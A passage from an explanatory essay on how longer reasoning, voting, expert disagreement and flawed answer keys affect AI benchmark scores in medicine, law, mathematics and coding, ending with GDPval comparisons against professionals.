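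The benefit varies by model. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared immediate and step-by-step answers on MedQA, MedBullets and difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*'s Clinical Challenge series. The table gives the average over all three.

| Model | Weights | Immediate answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| InternLM2.5 | 20 billion | 51.9% | 51.2% |
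| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 65.8% | 69.1% |

Huang, Geng and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough medical knowledge before thinking can help. But the small Qwen model that lost 1.6 points in their tests gained 2.2 in Thapa and colleagues' tests. Huang, Geng and colleagues also found that small models sometimes failed to give answers in the required format. Differences in prompts and formatting could therefore explain part of the small models' losses.

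### Teaching a model to think for longer

Huang, Geng and colleagues also trained models to write longer chains of thought. They collected 500 medical questions with detailed reasoning from OpenAI's o1 models and fine-tuned other models to imitate it. Some copies learned to write long, orderly solutions, and others learned to write an inner monologue with doubts and corrections. The results for the Qwen model with 72 billion weights were:

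| Version | Average tokens on MedQA | MedQA | *JAMA* cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Not reported | 74.3% | 50.2% |
| Step by step, no extra training | 375 | 79.6% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuned on short reasoning | 346 | 80.9% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned on long solutions | 631 | 84.9% | 58.7% |
| Fine-tuned on long monologues | 873 | 86.5% | 59.3% |

Across three models and all three tests, the monologue versions scored 6 to 11 points above immediate answers. Part of that gain comes from the fine-tuning, so the copies fine-tuned on short reasoning are a fairer comparison. The monologue versions beat those copies by about 6 points for this model and 3 for each of the other two. This comparison is still confounded, because the short examples came from GPT-4o and the long ones from o1, a stronger model.

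Answers were longer on the harder *JAMA* cases, averaging 1,076 tokens for the monologue version. In one case from 2024, the researchers removed the answer options. The patient, a 72-year-old man with a blood disorder, had an enlarged liver, hardened areas of bone and scar tissue around his kidneys. The original model diagnosed myelofibrosis, a known complication of his disorder. The monologue version considered that and several other possibilities, then correctly diagnosed Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare condition, citing the scarring around the kidneys. Doctors have to make open diagnoses like this one, but this case is a single example that the researchers chose.

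### When the extra thinking stops helping

In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the thinking budget, the number of tokens a model may write before it has to answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on up to 23,000 medical questions with DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. Accuracy rose with the budget up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell.

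They also tried forcing the models to reconsider by replacing the stop signal with the word "Wait" whenever a model was ready to answer. Earlier researchers had found that this helped with mathematics, but in medicine it made little difference and turned some right answers into wrong ones. For example, one model was asked which artery stops a fused kidney from rising to its normal position before birth, and it correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery. When it had to think again, it recalled faulty anatomy and changed its answer.

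Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to missing or incorrect knowledge. In another example, the small model trained on 1,000 questions wrote the longest argument of the three models but never reached the right answer, because it lacked the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery branches from the internal carotid. The same small model trained on 23,000 questions and the larger model both had this fact and answered correctly after a short argument.

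These examples are convincing, but they don't show how often missing knowledge is the cause. More training data and a larger model can improve reasoning as well as knowledge. The 4,000-token limit may also exist partly because the medical models were trained mostly on short solutions. Most of these were about 1,000 tokens long and few exceeded 3,000, while the mathematics examples in the earlier work ranged from about 2,500 to more than 15,000.

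In August 2025, Bi, Chen and colleagues reported in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* that the gains from longer thinking levelled off even earlier. They tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models of many sizes on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions, with thinking budgets of 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and with no limit. Thinking improved accuracy by 15 to 20% for small models and 5 to 10% for large ones. Most of the gain came within 256 tokens, and little came after 512. Neurology and gastroenterology needed more thinking than heart and lung medicine.

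The details are less reliable than the general pattern. Bi and colleagues fit their results with this formula, where the budget is in tokens and the model size is in billions of weights:

accuracy = 0.08 × ln(budget + 1) + 0.12 × ln(model size) + a constant for the dataset

Going from no thinking to 1,024 tokens would then add 0.08 × 6.93 = 0.55, or 55 points. That is far more than the reported gains, so the formula can't be right as published. With only 200 questions in each set, small differences between specialties could also be due to chance.

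One of their cases shows another problem with small thinking budgets, which can cut a model off while it is still comparing options. A woman has had nerve damage for eight months, but her doctors discovered her high blood sugar only two months ago, which makes diabetes an unlikely cause. The largest Qwen3 model gave the correct answer, an abnormal blood protein, with no thinking. With 256 tokens of thinking it named four possible causes, with 512 it named three, and with 1,024 it again gave only the correct answer. Accuracy may therefore rise with larger budgets partly because the model has room to finish.

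### More thinking and more false answers on recall tests

Tests of pure recall show more clearly what thinking can do without new facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models questions from three benchmarks without access to search. Questions in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric mainly require single facts, while those in FRAMES require a model to combine several. The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

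For most models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its scores barely changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium, but nothing more at high effort, even though it wrote more than twice as much. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smaller budget had cut off their reasoning.

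These results don't contradict the Llama model's large gain on factual questions. Zhao and colleagues compared longer thinking with shorter thinking, and note that some thinking can still be better than none. A short chain of thought may be enough for a model to retrieve the facts it has learned.

Longer thinking often made false answers more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, by 9 for GPT-5 and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. False answers became rarer in a few models, but mostly because those models declined more often. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the SimpleQA errors that disappeared did so because it declined to answer.

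A score that counts only right answers does not show this change. Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 obscure questions and gets 24 right and 16 wrong. After longer thinking, it attempts 60 and gets 27 right and 33 wrong. Its score rises by 3 points, but it gives about twice as many wrong answers, which could be worse for a patient asking about a drug.

The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how this happens. Asked when a researcher received an honour, it first suggested "maybe in 2005". At high effort it then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" of the date and gave it as the answer, which was wrong. In a set of wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Much of the extra thinking therefore came after the model had thought of its wrong answer.

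### Why thinking can't create a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with a limit from information theory. They call a fact arbitrary if no one can infer it from the question, such as a stranger's birthday. Each question has a finite list of possible answers, one of them correct. The model's weights are fixed after training, so further thinking only processes information that is already there. It can't add information about which answer is correct, which puts an upper limit on accuracy.

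Suppose training has left a model with four equally likely dates for a birthday. Whichever date it picks has a 25% chance of being right, and writing ten pages about the four dates will not change that. If the model starts answering such questions more often, most of its new answers will be false.

The limit applies to the best a model could do with everything it has learned, and an immediate answer may fall well short of that. Thinking can close the gap, as it seems to have done for the Llama model on MedQA. Many medical questions are also not arbitrary in this sense. A model that knows how a drug acts on the heart can work out some of its side effects without having read a list of them, but the name of the artery that supplies a particular area is much closer to an arbitrary fact like a birthday.

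### What a vote can and can't correct

A vote among several attempts has the same limitation, which a simple calculation shows. Suppose a question has two options and a model answers it five times, independently, with probability p of being right each time. The majority is right if at least three of the five answers are right:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If p is 60%, this comes to 68%. If p is 40%, it comes to 32%. More votes push the two results further apart:

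| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting, which selects the most common answer from several attempts, corrects random slips but reinforces consistent mistakes. A model that has learned a false fact will tend to repeat it in every attempt, so the majority will be wrong. If half the questions on an exam are prone to each kind of error, the model scores 50% with one vote, five votes or 25. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.

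In medical tests, the gains from voting have usually been small. With 64 votes, Thapa and colleagues' Llama model gained 2.2 points on factual questions and 0.5 on reasoning questions. Huang, Geng and colleagues tested voting with up to 32 answers on MedQA. The Qwen model with 72 billion weights rose from 74.3% to 74.6% when it answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step, it rose from 79.6% to a peak of 80.4%, then fell to 79.8%. The versions trained to think for longer gained 1.3 to 1.5 points.

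Liévin and colleagues earlier found a larger gain, about 7 points, for Codex on the same benchmark. Perhaps Codex made more random slips, which a vote can correct. This can't be confirmed from the overall scores, because a gain can be small either when the model gives almost the same answer every time or when voting helps on some questions and hurts on others. Researchers would have to report how often the model gets each question right.

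### Recovering from a wrong first idea

Longer thinking should help most when a first idea is wrong and the case contains evidence against it. Thapa and colleagues ran a relevant test in which each response began with a wrong suggestion. OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed, going from 74.4% to 74.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. MedReason-8B, a small medical model trained to imitate worked solutions, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%.

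The ability to think at length doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-4o, which lacks o4-mini's long reasoning, fell by 4.5 points, while Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, fell by 9.5. The models also differ in size and training, so the test can't isolate the effect of thinking time.

Still, o4-mini recovered, whereas gpt-oss-20b's reasoning led it to a false date. The difference probably lies in the questions. A patient's age, symptoms and blood results can all contradict a wrong diagnosis, so rereading the case can reveal the mistake, while a question about an obscure date contains nothing that could expose a wrong guess.

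### What looking things up changes

A model that can search a textbook can get information that is not in its weights, so the limit on a model thinking alone no longer applies. In the birthday example, one reliable record would raise the chance of a correct answer from 25% to nearly 100%. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, one search may help more than thousands of tokens of thinking.

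Thapa and colleagues argue that this makes reasoning the more fundamental problem in medicine. A doctor or a program can look up a dose, but not how to weigh the competing diagnoses for a particular patient. Looking things up also takes some reasoning, because a model has to decide what to search for and whether a source applies to the case.

In their own retrieval experiment, the researchers gave the Llama model the two most similar solved examples from a training collection for each question, which doesn't directly test the value of reference works. With the best collection, the model scored 57.3% on factual questions and 43.5% on reasoning questions, 0.4 and 2.8 points more than with step-by-step prompting alone. Fine-tuning the model on the same collection, including its worked solutions, led to lower scores of 54.9% and 41.2%. The retrieved examples may have supplied a missing fact,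 shown the model how to approach the question, or both.

Retrieved material can also be wrong or irrelevant. A misleading opening of a few words halved MedReason-8B's score, which suggests that some models would do badly with such material.

These studies did not test legal questions, but the same reasoning should apply to law. Whether a court allows 28 or 30 days for an appeal is close to an arbitrary fact, as is the name of the case that settled a point, so a model must have learned these facts or look them up. But a question about the meaning of a contract clause can include the contract itself, and longer thinking could help a model notice that a definition on page 3 changes the effect of a clause on page 40.

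### Thinking time and checkable answers

The results so far partly support the scaling claim. Medical exam scores rise with thinking time, but much of the gain comes early, and forcing a model to reconsider helps less than it does in mathematics. OpenAI's reasoning models also improved on GPT-4o less in medicine than in mathematics. In Huang, Geng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 91.0% on MedQA with step-by-step reasoning, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 95.1%, so its odds of a right answer were 1.9 times GPT-4o's. On the AIME mathematics contest, the full o1's odds were more than 20 times GPT-4o's.

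That comparison exaggerates the effect of thinking time, because the models also differ in training and o1 was a later version than o1-preview. GPT-4o's MedQA score was already near the maximum, where errors in the answer key can limit further gains. On the harder *JAMA* cases, the score rose from 63.8% to 73.2%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6. The researchers had chosen half of those cases because o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, did poorly on them, so the increase may understate the benefit.

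Checkability does not explain the pattern well, because a question can be easy to mark and still benefit little from longer thinking. SimpleQA's answers are short facts that a marker can compare with a reference. When people reviewed 300 of the automatic marks in Zhao and colleagues' study, they disagreed with only two. Yet longer thinking did little to improve accuracy on SimpleQA.

To predict whether longer thinking will help, it is more useful to know whether the answer follows from the question and what the model already knows than whether the answer is easy to check. A contest problem in mathematics states everything specific to it, so the solver needs only general rules and methods. This is more because mathematics can be formalized than because its answers are easy to check. Checkable answers may still matter indirectly, since models seem to learn to use a long chain of thought by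 practising on problems that a program can mark.

The medical tests can't show whether longer thinking helps with work that depends on judgment, because nearly all of their questions had one accepted answer. Longer thinking might help a model find a risk it had missed or explain its choice better, but neither improvement would raise its exam score if its final answer still didn't match the key.

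## Agreement studies: how expert disagreement limits measured scores

Medical and legal benchmarks mostly compare a model's answer with a key that one or more experts wrote. How well a score reflects the model's ability depends on how much disagreement among those experts lowers the highest score a model can be expected to get.

### A ceiling for questions with two options

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a patient has a certain disease. Assume that every case has one right answer, and that each expert is right with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

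agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two experts agree on 70% of cases, q is (1 + √0.4) / 2 = 0.816. A faultless model matches an expert's key exactly when that expert is right, so it scores about 82%. (The equation has another solution, 18%, which would mean that experts are usually wrong.)

The majority view of three experts makes a better key. It is right if at least two of them are right:

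q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.54 + 0.37 = 0.91

| How often two experts agree | Ceiling with one expert's key | Ceiling with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

When experts agree on 70% of cases, a model as accurate as they are would score 70%, below the ceiling of 82%. A model that scored 75% would therefore be more accurate than the expert who wrote the answer key.

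An unreliable key also makes progress look slower. If m is the model's true accuracy, its expected score is:

score = m × q + (1 − m) × (1 − q)

Each point of true improvement adds 2q − 1 points to the measured score, where q is the probability that an expert's judgment is correct. When experts agree on 70% of cases, that is 0.63 points, so a model whose true accuracy rose from 60% to 90% would gain 19 points instead of 30. If the same expert grades the model's answers during training, 2q − 1 is also the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers. An unreliable expert therefore slows the model's learning and also makes the score understate how much it has learned.

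### Where the assumptions fail

Real cases vary in difficulty, which lowers the highest score a model can get. Suppose experts always get 40% of cases right and can only guess between two answers on the other 60%. Two experts still agree on 70% of cases, but each is right only 70% of the time, so a faultless model scored against either expert's answers gets 70%. Using the majority answer of three experts doesn't help, because the majority of three guesses is still a guess. If experts are equally good and agree on 70% of cases, a faultless model can therefore score at most 82%.

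Experts may also share an error. Suppose that in 10% of cases they all follow the same outdated guideline and give the same wrong answer. To agree on 70% of all cases, they must then agree on two-thirds of the rest. Each expert would be right 71% of the time overall, a majority of three would be right 80% of the time, and a panel of any size would be right at most 90% of the time. A model that learned from the same outdated textbooks would make the same mistake, and could score above the ceiling.

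Some cases have no single right answer. In the earlier example, 60% of lawyers would advise the client to settle and 40% would advise going to trial. Two lawyers chosen at random agree 52% of the time, and applying the formula gives each an accuracy of 60%, as if every lawyer who favoured a trial were mistaken. If one random lawyer writes the key, a model does best by always recommending settlement, which scores 60% on average. Using the majority of a large panel instead makes the key more stable but not more correct, and the same advice then scores 100% while a recommendation to go to trial scores zero.

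### How often doctors agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite agreement figures from several specialties. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but not clearly cancerous. Radiologists disagree in roughly 30 to 40% of cases. Researchers in psychiatry often report kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

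kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa ranged from below 0.20 to above 0.60 across 23 diagnoses. For major depression it was 0.28.

Some of this disagreement comes from individual doctors being inconsistent rather than from doctors holding different views. Pathologists who looked at the same atypia slide twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

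Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a model's reply met a HealthBench criterion. For most replies, two physicians judged each criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion. If their errors were random and independent, agreement of 77.5% would mean each physician was right about 87% of the time. But physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people giving that answer at random at the same rate would agree in 65% of cases, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

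Most of the variation in verdicts, 81.8%, was specific to the case. The criterion being judged explained 15.8% and the physician judging it 2.4%, so differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the variation. Leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, and no two specialties differed significantly. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the case-specific variation comes from physicians being inconsistent.

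Another group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% where information was missing or the question was unclear. It was 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

This result need not contradict the idea that doctors disagree mainly because several answers are defensible, since the physicians were judging replies against a stated criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply explained the options. The result supports the use of rubrics, which need consistent marking, but it does not show that doctors agree about unsettled medicine.

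### Script concordance tests

Medical educators have long used a type of exam designed for uncertain cases. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how to write one. The candidate reads a short case and a hypothesis, such as a possible diagnosis. A new finding follows, and the candidate says how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. The score depends on how a panel of experts answered. In the usual method:

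credit = experts who chose the candidate's answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

Suppose a woman is suddenly short of breath, the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new finding is that she took a long flight last week. Of ten experts, six answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0. A candidate earns 1 point for answering +1, 0.5 for +2 and 0.17 for 0. Doctors who answered with the same spread as the panel would average 0.77, while a model that always chose the most popular answer would earn full credit. Against a key written by one randomly chosen panel member, that model would average 0.6. Scoring by popularity therefore removes the limit that disagreement puts on scores, but it also gives full credit for any mistake that most of the panel shares.

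In 2025 McCoy and colleagues published a study in the journal *NEJM AI* that put 750 such questions to ten language models. They compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists these scores:

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Score |
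|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

Three of the four reasoning models scored below GPT-4o. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, called o1-preview's result surprising because that model usually beats GPT-4o on medical benchmarks. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The reasoning models chose extreme answers too often, and models often failed to recognise when a new finding should change nothing.

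This is some of the best evidence that practice on checkable problems helps less with clinical judgment. Disagreement among the panel can't explain why the models trailed the doctors, because both took the same test. But the models differ in more than their reasoning training. Although a reasoning model scored highest, its odds were only 1.2 times GPT-4o's, compared with 3.2 times on HealthBench.

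Part of the shortfall may come from how models use the scale. In the blood-clot example, a model that answers +2 gets the direction of the evidence right but still loses half the credit. All five models are also more than a year old.

A test can go further and ask the model to predict how experts would divide. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full spread of expert answers, so that a benchmark can distinguish a mistake from agreement with a minority. One simple score is:

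score = 100 − half the sum of the differences between predicted and actual percentages

For the client who might settle, the actual split is 60% for settlement and 40% for trial. A model that predicts 100% for settlement is 40 points off on each option and scores 60. A model that predicts an even split scores 90.

Such tests take a lot of experts' time. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* points out that even ordinary script concordance tests require several specialists to answer many questions carefully and consistently. Measuring the spread of expert opinion accurately takes even more people. If 60% of a profession holds a view, the share holding it in a random panel of ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 5 in a panel of 100.

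### Judges and lawyers

Legal experts can disagree more than the medical experts in these studies. In 1974 Partridge and Eldridge gave identical case files to 50 federal judges in the United States. For one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88%.

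If those two judges had heard the same cases, they could have agreed on at most 17% of them, with both granting 5% and both refusing 12%. The ceiling formula has no solution for agreement below 50%, because equally accurate experts with independent errors agree at least half the time. Unless their cases were very different, the two judges were applying different standards. A model that learned one judge's standard perfectly would fail a test based on the other's decisions.

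Judges also disagree about the same case. When nine judges split five to four, only 16 of the 36 possible pairs agree, or 44%. The majority's ruling still becomes law that lower courts have to follow. A question about how the court ruled therefore has a definite answer, even though the judges disagreed and one different appointment might have reversed the ruling.

In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, five lawyers marked answers to an Indian exam paper on practice and procedure. Their marks differed widely, but they agreed on which answers were better. Rankings may therefore be more reliable than marks for written legal work, although the evidence is limited to five markers and one exam paper.

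### Wrong keys in mathematics and coding

Measured scores also have a ceiling in fields with checkable answers, because people write the answer keys and tests, which can contain mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The reference site systems-analysis.ru counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of the original 350.

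If every one of those errors had made the answer key impossible to match, a perfect model would have scored only 58%. The real ceiling was probably higher, since a mistake in a problem's wording does not always change its answer. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that correcting the errors raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly unchanged. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, so errors in that tier now limit scores very little.

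Software tests can reject good work in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a program runs hidden tests on the model's solution. Three software engineers had vetted each problem before the benchmark's release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

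- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description did not mention. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered extra work. One description explained a single bug, while the tests checked the repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

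The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, a model that had not memorized solutions could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so slow progress near the top may have had little to do with ability. A model that has memorized a solution can still pass an otherwise impossible test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning showed that it had memorized a required parameter from the software's release notes.

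FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching research papers, found the same problem when it audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. A faultless model would therefore score between about 50% and 70% on these questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, and that it may be neither a gas nor chemically noble.

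*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the exam, reports lower expert disagreement than FutureHouse found: 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed, so much of the difference from FutureHouse's result may come from the counting rule.

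Developers concentrate errors of this kind when they make an exam hard by keeping only questions on which models fail to match the key. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the exam keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 with a wrong key, provided no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Questions with wrong keys then make up 21% of the exam. OpenAI's audit examined problems that a model had failed to solve, so for the same reason its 59.4% is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

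### Correctable error and lasting disagreement

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair all of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 of its 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many corrections changed only the worked explanation, which does not affect a model's score. On questions whose statement or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all text-only questions, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. Together, these gains imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty statement or answer.

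Models may look somewhat better on the repaired exam than they are. Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts by leading models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but a wrong answer that many models share could still have influenced the new answer key.

Reviewers found the official answer wrong in 37% of the mathematics questions that failed the first check and 38% of those in biology and medicine. The proportions are similar even though biology is far less formal than mathematics. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers could not tell whether the official answer was right for about two-thirds to three-quarters of these questions. For the humanities, this partly reflects a decision to be cautious in fields without a reliable check. Physics, however, was among the fields that Zhai and colleagues set out to repair, so uncertainty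 does not depend only on how formal a subject is.

An answer can fail to match the key for reasons that call for different remedies:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the key | Experts who check the sources agree that it is wrong | Correct it once |
| Missing information | Experts agree more when the question says more | Rewrite the question |
| Inconsistent expert | The expert gives a different answer on another day | Ask more experts |
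| Several defensible answers | Experts still differ after seeing the same facts and each other's reasons | Score against the spread of answers |

FrontierMath's errors were mostly correctable, and medicine has correctable error too. In the HealthBench conversations with uncertainty labels, physicians disagreed on about 19% of cases. If clearer questions reduced disagreement in the incomplete conversations to the level of the others, the total would fall to about 13%, a reduction of roughly three-tenths. Borgohain and Mariathas did not test whether adding the missing information reduces disagreement. The 13% would remain even in conversations that physicians considered free of uncertainty.

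### How much of the gap a ceiling could explain

The gains from GPT-4o to later models allow a rough estimate of how much marking errors reduce measured progress. In olympiad mathematics, the score rose by 44 points and the odds of success by a factor of 9.1. On HealthBench, the score rose from 32% to 60%, a gain of 28 points, and the odds rose by a factor of 3.2. If 13% of HealthBench verdicts are wrong at random, as the agreement rate of 77.5% implies, the scores without marking errors would have been about 26% and 63%. The gain would then be 38 points, and the odds would have risen by a factor of 5.0.

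On these assumptions, marking errors account for 10 points of the 16-point difference between the two gains. If the gains are measured in log-odds instead, marking errors account for somewhat less than half of the difference. The estimate assumes that the mathematics answer key is perfect and ignores the different weights of the criteria.

It also assumes that all criteria are equally hard to judge. If physicians judged 55% of them perfectly and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 77.5% of the time, but the 28-point gain would correspond to a true gain of 51 points, and medicine would not lag at all. That extreme is unlikely, because the physicians' guesses alone would give a useless reply a score of about 22% before any penalties, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 16%. For this pair of benchmarks, a reasonable guess is that disagreement explains about half of the gap, with a wide margin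 of error.

Expert disagreement explains less of a low score when some models match the experts much more often than others. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared 160 chatbot answers with the majority opinion of experts who agreed only moderately with one another. Overall, 57.5% of the answers matched. But ChatGPT matched in 82.5% of cases and Gemini in only 37.5%, so expert disagreement can't account for most of Gemini's shortfall. Of the 68 answers that didn't match, 49 raised a safety concern. Even if all of the other 19 were acceptable, the overall score would rise only to 69%.

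A ceiling also cannot explain why a model scores lower than people marked by the same experts. On the Indian practice and procedure paper, the same five lawyers gave Gemini's answers about 13 marks fewer than the human answers. Random marking errors tend to shrink such a gap, because they pull the expected scores of good and bad answers closer together. If the lawyers' marks were unreliable in this way, the true gap was wider than 13 marks.

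## Comparisons with professionals on realistic work

A practising professional can often tell a mistake from a defensible alternative, whereas an answer key counts both as wrong. Several research teams have therefore asked professionals to compare a model's finished work with a colleague's, or to say whether they would use the model's work. If checkable answers explain AI's uneven progress, models should come closest to matching professionals in programming and lag further behind in law and healthcare.

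### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers, registered nurses and nurse practitioners. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional delivered.

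The main results use 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Other experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, so each model received nine judgements per task and 45 per occupation.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, with experts rating 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. Among OpenAI's models, the win rate was 12.5% for GPT-4o, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. The odds of winning were 3.8 times as high for o3 as for GPT-4o, close to the factor of 3.2 for the same two models on HealthBench. The two factors are only loosely comparable, because beating a professional is different from giving a right answer, but both are well below the factor of 9.1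 in olympiad mathematics.

Patwardhan and colleagues also report, in a later version of the paper, that more reasoning effort raised the win rate by up to 4.3 points for o3 and 6.1 points for GPT-5. For GPT-5, that multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.3. This is some evidence that longer thinking improves work without an answer key, which the medical exams could not show.

Scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's odds of a win or tie are 6.2 times those of Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI developed both GPT-5.5 and the benchmark, and it reported these figures itself, so they need independent confirmation. An average over 44 occupations can also hide weak results in a few. GPT-5.5 would still score 84.9% if it matched or beat lawyers, registered nurses and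 nurse practitioners only half the time, as long as it averaged 87.5% in the other 41 occupations.

### Which occupations came first

The results by occupation partly fit the hypothesis. Experts usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of human software developers, according to *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Transformer's news article on the 2025 results. Models did less well in many jobs that depend on building relationships, working out what a client really wants or making judgement calls that go beyond the data.

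However, Claude also matched or outdid professional editors and the specialists who manage government grants. No program can decide whether an edit has improved an article, so checkability does not explain why editing ranked near the top. Transformer suggests that models succeeded when the request contained all the context they needed.

An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues supports this suggestion. They shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. A lawyer whose client leaves out an important fact faces the same difficulty. Toner lists the availability of context as a cause of uneven progress separate from checkability, but here it could produce much the same ranking of occupations as checkability would.

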